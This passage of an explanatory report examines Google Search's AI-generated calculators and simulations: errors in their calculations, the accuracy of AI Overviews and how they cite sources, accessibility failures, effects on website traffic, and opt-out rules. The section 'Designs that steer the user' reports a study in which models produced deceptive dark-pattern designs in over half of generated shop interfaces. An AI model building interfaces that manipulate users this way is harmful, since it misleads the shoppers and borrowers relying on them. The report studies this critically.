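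Other simplifications produce wrong answers. Suppose a pH simulation lets a student mix equal volumes of two strong acids, one at pH 2 and one at pH 4. Code that averages the two pH values would show pH 3. But the pH scale is logarithmic, so the first acid has 100 times the hydrogen ion concentration of the second. The mixture's hydrogen ion concentration is (0.01 + 0.0001) ÷ 2 = 0.00505 moles per liter, which is about pH 2.3.

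Even the corrected code would be unreliable for lemon juice. It assumes that the acid has already released all its hydrogen ions, but citric acid releases more of them as it is diluted. Because the slider would look the same to a student in every version, the page should state that its calculation applies only to strong acids.

Automated review can catch some of these problems before a student sees the page. In the teaching system built by Kovshov and colleagues, AI reviewers examine both the code and the page as it appears in a browser. They look for faults in the layout, the displayed measurements and the controls, and for tasks that a student can't complete. The basic layout of one chemistry simulation was sound, but its table of flasks ran off the edge and its readouts covered other items.

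Corrections could also cause new faults. The share of simulations that passed each type of check didn't rise steadily from round to round, which the researchers attribute to dependencies between the parts of a simulation. A developer who fixes a layout therefore needs to test the calculations again.

### False and outdated facts

A calculator with correct code can still start from a wrong number. For example, it might fill in an average mortgage rate from an old article or for a different type of loan. The prototype's instructions require the model to look up facts, but it can still use a poor source or misread a good one.

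Two widely reported tests in 2026 examined Google's AI answers in general rather than its interactive tools, but they are still relevant because Search can put the same facts into either. In the first, the AI startup Oumi analyzed 4,326 Google searches using SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. According to TechSpot, AI Overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025, when they used Gemini 2, and 91% by February 2026, with Gemini 3. Oumi used AI tools to grade the answers, and those tools can also make mistakes.

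TechSpot also reported an estimate of more than 57 million inaccurate answers an hour. That is roughly a tenth of the searches Google handles in that time, so the estimate would be right only if every search produced an AI Overview. Many don't, so the true number is probably much lower.

An interface that combines many facts can be wrong in more places. If a page contained ten facts, each with a 91% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, all ten would be right only 39% of the time. Real pages won't match this figure exactly, because errors often come from a shared source and some facts are easier to find than others. One wrong entry can make a whole comparison misleading, for example by ranking the wrong phone first.

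The second test was *Google Search*, by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that assesses technology for children. It found that AI Overviews and AI Mode gave different answers to the same question from one search to the next, and presented right and wrong answers with equal confidence. *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (Bonggolto, 2026) reported that the researchers ran more than 2,600 searches from child accounts with Google's SafeSearch filter on.

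Google rejected the findings. In a statement quoted by McNeal (2026) in *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe*, the company called the queries "ambiguous and contrived" and said they didn't reflect how people use Search. This is a fair objection to using the test to estimate how often ordinary users get bad answers. It is a weaker objection to the finding that answers were inconsistent. Popular Science's *Study* also reported inconsistency in its coverage of Oumi's test, where repeating a search could change a wrong overview to a correct one.

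Users can run an important search twice and compare the answers. If they conflict, at least one needs checking, but even matching answers may share the same mistake.

### Where Search shows its sources

People usually check a fact by opening its source. Both AI Overviews and AI Mode cite sources within the text of an answer (Common Sense Media, 2026). In October 2026, Google announced more of these inline links in both features (Gangwar, 2026, *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites*). Google also promised more context about sources in its own post, *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (Budaraju, 2026).

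In November, Google began adding a "Dive Deeper" section below AI Mode answers. It shows links to related articles with thumbnails and descriptions (Keverenge, 2026, *Google gives publishers more visibility in AI Mode*). These articles can help a user learn more about a subject, but a number in a generated tool may have come from another source.

It is less clear how Search cites facts inside an interactive result. In the August announcement, Verma promised "links to learn more" in Search's practice quizzes but mentioned no source links for the interactive visuals. If a pH scale places lemon juice at 2.3, the user may want to know whether that number came from a chemistry reference, a food blog or the model itself. A link beside the whole answer wouldn't necessarily show where the number came from.

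One of the prototype's post-processors removed citations from the JavaScript, so users would see no source for a number in the code unless the model had also cited it in the visible text.

Even a visible link may not support the claim beside it. Oumi found that with Gemini 2, the cited sources didn't support 37% of the accurate AI Overviews, so users who opened the links couldn't confirm those answers. TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews* reported that the problem grew with Gemini 3. Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited sources.

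Responding to Oumi's test, Google acknowledged that AI models can make mistakes but argued that SimpleQA contains flaws and wrong data. Google's August post on interactive visuals gives no accuracy figures for them.

### Pages that some people cannot use

A calculator can give the right answer and still be unusable for someone who can't see its labels or operate a mouse. In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested 90 websites that AI coding agents had built from written requests, including a course catalog, a meal planner and a travel journal with charts. Eighty received a perfect score for function, but none was fully accessible.

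Every site had text with too little contrast against its background. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard, require a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text. A common light gray (#999999) on white has a ratio of about 2.8 to 1. Twenty-five of the 30 travel sites also had faults in their charts or other graphics, such as missing the names that screen readers read aloud to blind users. A generated pH scale with an unnamed marker would have the same problem.

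The sites scored an average of 88 out of 100 for accessibility, but this score can overstate how accessible they are. It depends on the share of page elements with faults and the share of accessibility rules broken, so a site can score well even if its one faulty element is the button that a blind person needs.

Three blind testers tried a few of the sites. Each reported five to ten problems on a meal planner where automated tools had flagged 15 elements, but only two or three on a travel site where the tools had flagged 25. Such tools can find missing labels quickly, but the number of elements they flag is a poor guide to how much trouble a person will have.

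The coding agents mentioned accessibility in 39 of the 81 runs where the researchers could read their reasoning, but no agent ran an accessibility check. When the researchers added general accessibility guidance to 24 of the setups, the average score rose from 88 to 92, but the score for function fell by 19 points. An agent that repairs accessibility therefore has to check afterward that the page still works.

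The tested agents used no Gemini models and built whole websites rather than search results, so these rates may not apply to Search. Users can test the most basic requirement by pressing the Tab key to see whether they can reach and operate every control without a mouse.

### Designs that steer the user

An interface can also mislead people even when its numbers are correct. A mortgage calculator might display the 30-year loan's monthly payment of $1,799 in large type and hide the total interest, making the 15-year loan at $2,532 a month look like a bad deal. Researchers call this a deceptive design, or dark pattern.

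In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked four models to create parts of online shops, such as product lists, shopping carts and membership forms. Interaction designers examined all 1,080 results and found at least one deceptive design in 55.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 Beta produced the most, and DeepSeek-V3 the fewest. The most common methods were using color to push people toward a choice and hiding essential information. One product list showed high ratings without the number of reviews behind them. The same fault could easily appear in a generated shopping comparison.

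Even prompts that mentioned no one's interests produced deceptive designs about 52% of the time, judging from the published averages. A third of the prompts told the model to serve business goals such as maximizing sales, which raised that rate by 15.8 percentage points. Asking the model to follow principles of user-centered design reduced it by only 5.8 points.

Shops have an unusually strong reason to steer people, and models have presumably learned from many existing shop pages. The rate was much lower for search panels and order tracking, so it is probably lower for a physics simulation too. Product comparisons and loan calculators are more like the cases that caused trouble.

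In a second experiment with 216 components, the researchers tried several ways to reduce deceptive designs. Adding human values to the system instructions worked better than focusing on usability or telling the model to avoid deceptive designs. Google could use this method in Search, but it hasn't published Search's instructions, so outsiders can't tell whether it already does.

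## What website owners can do

A borrower who wants to compare two loans usually needs a website with a calculator. Search can now build that calculator, using a formula the model learned in training and interest rates from a page on the web. The publisher of those rates may get a link, but the borrower has little reason to click it because they can finish the comparison on the results page. Search Engine Journal pointed out in August 2026 that AI summaries compete with pages people read, and that generated interfaces extend this competition to pages people use.

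### What a site stands to lose

Calculator sites are the most exposed, because they usually earn money from ads beside the tool or from sending borrowers to lenders, and both depend on a visit. According to Search Engine Journal, the easiest tools to reproduce are those that apply publicly known formulas to generic inputs, such as mortgage calculators, unit converters and learning simulations. For example, a body mass index calculator divides weight in kilograms by the square of height in meters, which a model can code in a few lines. Some software companies give away simple converters to attract customers, and they could lose this way of reaching buyers.

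A news publisher has less to fear from generated tools, because a tool can't calculate the result of a council vote; somebody has to report it. But once the report is online, an AI answer can restate the main facts, and the publisher loses the ad views and the chance to sell a subscription. Ordinary AI summaries are therefore the greater threat to most articles, though a generated interface could replace a publisher's explainer or interactive chart.

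Customers still have to buy a shop's goods somewhere, so it may not matter if Search answers a question about shoe sizes, as long as they come back to order. It matters much more if a generated comparison sends them to a competitor. Suppose 2% of a shop's visitors buy something and each sale brings $20 in profit. Losing 1,000 likely customers to a rival would cost the shop $400, while losing 1,000 people who only wanted the size chart might cost nothing. A calculator site that earns $10 per 1,000 visits would lose $10 whatever those visitors wanted, but it has no other income.

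### What the traffic figures show

From January to April 2026, 68.01% of Google searches in the United States ended without a click, according to SparkToro's *In 2026, Less than One Third of Google Searches* (2026). The data came from a panel of desktop and mobile users run by Similarweb, a web analytics company. SparkToro assumed that two-thirds of searches took place on phones and treated a mobile search as over after ten seconds of inactivity. That rule could miss clicks by people who read the results slowly. But the data also excluded Google's mobile app, where SparkToro expects people to click even less.

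The 68% includes cases where people searched again instead of clicking, so not all of those searches ended with an answer on Google's page. The remaining 32% includes clicks on ads and on Google's own services, such as Maps and YouTube, so fewer than 32% of searches led to a visit to an independent website.

SparkToro reported that 60.45% of searches in 2024 ended without a click, which makes the increase about 7.6 percentage points. But it also reported that the share of searches with a click had fallen by 9.51 points, which implies a 2024 no-click figure of 58.5%. Because the 2024 data also came from a different company's panel, the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

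SparkToro said AI Overviews had almost certainly driven the increase, though Search Engine Land noted that the study didn't isolate their effect. Based on SparkToro's numbers, they probably explain only part of it. If overviews appear on 20% of searches and cut clicks on those searches by 60%, they reduce total clicks by about 12%, but the share of searches with a click fell by 19% to 23%, depending on which 2024 figure is right. This estimate is rough because SparkToro gave the 20% as a minimum and Google already showed some overviews in 2024.

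SparkToro's figure of 0.34% for searches that moved into AI Mode is compatible with Google's figure of a billion monthly AI Mode users. SparkToro counted searches in American browsers, while Google counted people around the world, who presumably qualify by using AI Mode once in a month. Someone who makes 300 searches a month and takes one into AI Mode is a monthly user, but AI Mode accounts for only 0.33% of their searches. Google also said that AI Mode queries were more than doubling every quarter, but even if AI Mode's share of searches had doubled three times since SparkToro's study, it would still be under 3%.

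The Pew Research Center found that people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of search visits with an AI summary and 15% of those without one. Fortune reported in July 2025 that people also ended their browsing session more often after seeing a summary, just over a quarter of the time compared with 16%. The summaries may not be responsible for the whole difference, because Google shows them more often for long questions, and people may have clicked less on those anyway.

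A study published in April 2026 on SSRN, a repository for research papers, found a smaller drop. According to TechWyse's *68% of U.S. Google Searches Ended Without a Click in Early 2026*, clicks on ordinary results fell by 38% when AI Overviews appeared, and the share of searches without a click rose from 54% to 72%.

None of these studies separates the effect of generated tools from the effect of AI summaries. Pew's findings came out before Search had generative UI, and the other two studies predate its worldwide release in August 2026. The studies give owners of calculator sites an idea of what happens when Google answers a question on its own page, but they don't measure how many more visits those sites would lose if Google generated a working calculator there.

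Some publishers' losses began before AI answers appeared. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and the company cut 21% of its staff. Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, about two-thirds of the way through that period. Vox Media, which began selling parts of its business in May 2026, blamed the "decimation of search traffic".

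### Measuring the exposure

An owner can start by listing the site's tools and marking those that a model could rebuild from public information. The owner can then use Google Search Console, a free service, to find out how often people see and click those tools' pages in Search.

Search Console also has separate reports for AI features. When Google announced them, they counted only impressions, meaning how often a site's links appeared (Google, *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console*, 2026). Owners could see which pages had appeared and break the figures down by country, device and date. On 1 December, Google added clicks, groups of queries and the site's share of AI impressions (Schwartz, *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*, 2026).

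The first results were mixed. Google said that half of the sites with daily impressions in its Search AI features had a higher click-through rate (the share of impressions that lead to a click) there than in Search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, found that most of the sites he checked did not. AI impressions had risen on all of them, but click-through rates had fallen on most. Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, checked ten sites and found that their combined click-through rate from AI Overviews and AI Mode was less than half the rate from web search.

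Google's claim could still be correct, since it would hold even if half of all sites did no better in AI features, and a small sample could come mostly from that half. Wilson-Beales acknowledged that his sites weren't a fair sample of the web.

The reports are less useful for spotting competition from generated tools. In August, they didn't distinguish generated interfaces from ordinary AI Overviews, and none of the additions Schwartz listed in December would change that. They also can't show how many people would have visited if Google had shown no AI answer.

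Owners can roughly estimate how much traffic they lose to Google's generated tools by comparing pages. Suppose clicks on a site's mortgage calculators fell by 30% after August and clicks on its articles fell by 18%. Generated tools might explain some of the 12-point difference, but so might a drop in demand for mortgages. A site that offers the same calculator in English and German has a better comparison, because Google's August launch in AI Mode was in English only. If the English version lost far more traffic than the German one, generated tools would be a more likely cause. This comparison works best for the weeks before November, when Google changed the model and may have added languages.

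### Offering something Search cannot rebuild

A site is harder to replace if it has information or services that Google can't get elsewhere. Search Engine Journal's examples include private data, tasks that require a login and connections to other systems. For example, a mortgage site could let borrowers apply to several lenders and receive real offers based on their income and credit history, while a calculator generated by Google can only estimate the payment at a given rate, such as 6%.

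Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, published on 3 June 2026, gives similar advice, recommending "unique, non-commodity content". Nick Fox of Google told Smith that the web is particularly good for expertise and individual experience. He said a shopper wants to hear from someone who has used a product and knows what broke.

Original information protects a site only if people still have to visit to benefit from it. If a reviewer spends three months testing phone chargers and publishes the results in a table, Search can easily put them into a comparison. If the reviewer puts the table behind a login, Search can't readily use it, but fewer people will find it. One compromise is to publish the main findings and keep the full data for a service, such as a tool that recommends a charger for the devices in a customer's account.

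This protection may also weaken. Search Engine Journal noted that Google's promised mini apps would narrow the gap between a temporary generated page and a permanent tool. If Google lets the apps use a person's email or calendar, they could do some tasks that now require an account on another site.

SparkToro recommends that owners stop treating traffic as the main measure of success and try to become better known on platforms they don't own. This may suit a shoe company, whose customers can see its name in an AI answer and buy the shoes later. It's of little use to a calculator site that earns money only when visitors see its ads.

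### Opting out

In June 2026, Google began testing a Search Console control for opting out of AI features with a small group of UK site owners. It had made the control available worldwide by 1 September, according to *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* (Schwartz, 2026). Sites stay in these features unless their owners opt out.

An owner who opts out removes the site's links and content from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, Google's mobile feed. Google's *Search generative AI control* says the change generally takes a few days. The company says it doesn't use the choice to rank the site in ordinary results.

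Google also offers older controls, which do different things:

| Control | What it does | What it doesn't do |
|---|---|---|
| Search generative AI control | Removes links and content from AI features in Search and Discover | Affect ordinary results or AI training |
| Nosnippet | Keeps a page's text out of AI Overviews | Keep the text preview in ordinary results, which also disappears |
| Google-Extended | Limits the use of content to train Gemini models, including those that write AI answers in Search | Stop AI answers from using or linking to the page |
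| Noindex | Removes a page from Google Search | Let the page keep any traffic from Search |

A site owner can apply the new control to part of a site by registering a folder as a separate property in Search Console. A finance publisher could exclude its folder of calculators while keeping its news articles in AI answers. But no setting lets an owner allow links in text summaries while keeping the site's content out of generated tools.

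Opting out doesn't stop Google from building a similar tool. Google warns that content from other sites will remain in its AI features and "may appear similar to yours". The model can build a mortgage calculator without using another site, because it learned the formula in training. Google-Extended wouldn't help either, since it can't remove what a model has already learned.

An excluded site could therefore end up with an ordinary link below an AI answer that uses its competitors' pages. Suppose a site receives 100 clicks a month from AI features and 300 from ordinary results for the same searches. If it opts out, it loses the 100 AI clicks and needs a third more ordinary clicks to make up for them. Some of the same people may find the ordinary link, but the AI answer will probably still appear above it. Wilson-Beales describes a site's AI clicks as the traffic put at risk by opting out,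 which may be more than the site would lose.

News publishers may have more to lose by opting out. NewzDash, which sells news-tracking data, looked at search results that had Top Stories headlines and found that Google placed them inside the AI Overview in 15.5% of those it tracked in the US and 17.46% in the UK. NewzDash's founder, John Shehata, thinks publishers who opt out will probably disappear from those headlines too, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* (2026). Google hasn't confirmed this, and NewzDash didn't publish its sample size or the dates of its data.

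The control doesn't override a shop's choices in Google Ads or Merchant Center, where shops upload product information for Google to display. A shop could exclude its buying guides and keep using those services. AI answers would then no longer send visitors to its guides, but they could still send visitors to a competitor's.

### What the UK regulator requires

Google was already working on an opt-out when the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) made one compulsory on 3 June 2026. The CMA could do this because it had designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search in October 2025. That status lets the CMA set rules for a company with substantial and entrenched market power.

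The CMA's rule covers anyone who puts content on the web, so calculator sites and shops have the same rights as newspapers. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) explains that a site can be based anywhere, but the rule applies only to AI answers that Google shows to users in the UK. Google must not rank a site lower in ordinary results, in the UK or elsewhere, for opting out. The CMA also said the rule would apply to the changes Google announced in May, which include generated interfaces and mini apps.

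Under the rule, Google must report impressions, clicks and click-through rates for its AI features, and give sites referral data showing which visits came from those features. A shop could use the referral data to find out whether visitors from AI answers buy anything, which would be more useful than a count of clicks. *The publisher conduct requirement* (CMA, 2026) set a deadline of 3 December 2026 for most of these duties, and Google added click data to Search Console two days before the deadline. Google has another three months to let owners exclude individual pages.

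Google had objected that page-level controls would require it to crawl sites more often and could confuse users. The CMA said it had seen no evidence that extra crawling was needed, and Google later agreed that the controls were feasible. Page-level controls could help a site that has one valuable calculator among hundreds of articles.

The CMA rejected some of the publishers' other requests. Several publishers wanted separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode, because they might be happy to leave AI Mode but feel unable to leave AI Overviews. Google replied that the two were becoming a single experience. The CMA decided that more controls could make the choice too complicated, and it also let Google combine the traffic figures for both features. The PPA, a British trade association for publishers, welcomed the page-level controls but said the CMA had not adopted some of its key recommendations.

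### The publishers' case and Google's reply

Publishers object that Google uses their work to keep visitors away from their sites. The financial analyst Richard Kramer told the New York Times that Google "is reducing everyone to raw data providers". If those providers can't earn a living, Google's answers could suffer too. For example, if sites that collect current mortgage rates closed, a generated mortgage calculator would still have its formula but fewer places to find those rates.

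Google replies that it still sends billions of clicks to websites every day, and that AI features lead people to search more often and ask new kinds of questions. Both claims are compatible with SparkToro's figures. If the share of searches with a click fell from 40% to 32% while the number of searches rose by 25%, the total number of clicks would stay the same. However, the clicks might go to different sites, so a calculator site could lose visitors while restaurant pages gained them.

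Google has also changed how it displays links. By June, it had added website previews, labels for publications the user subscribes to, and more links within AI answers. In October, it added the clearer links and source context that Budaraju announced. These changes may help a newspaper whose article contains more than the summary does. They are less likely to help a calculator site, because a borrower who has worked out a monthly payment on the results page doesn't need another calculator.

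Critics argue that the opt-out doesn't give sites a real choice. Some publishers told the CMA that AI Overviews are too prominent for them to leave. Rahul Jain, whose company Noble helps brands appear in AI answers, argued that opting out would hurt most publishers more than it helped them. He has a commercial interest in that view, but the academics Spencer Cohen and Todd Davies also expect opt-outs to be ineffective. In their response to the CMA, they called for compulsory licensing, arguing that Google's greater bargaining power had undermined publishers' right under an EU law to refuse the use of their content or charge for it.

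The CMA expects the opt-out to improve publishers' position in negotiations with Google, and says it will bring forward further measures on "a fair exchange of value" if they are needed. The threat to withdraw content is strongest when Google can't find it elsewhere. A newspaper with exclusive reporting might persuade Google to pay for it, at least until other outlets repeat the story. A calculator site has almost no bargaining power because anyone can use the formula for free.
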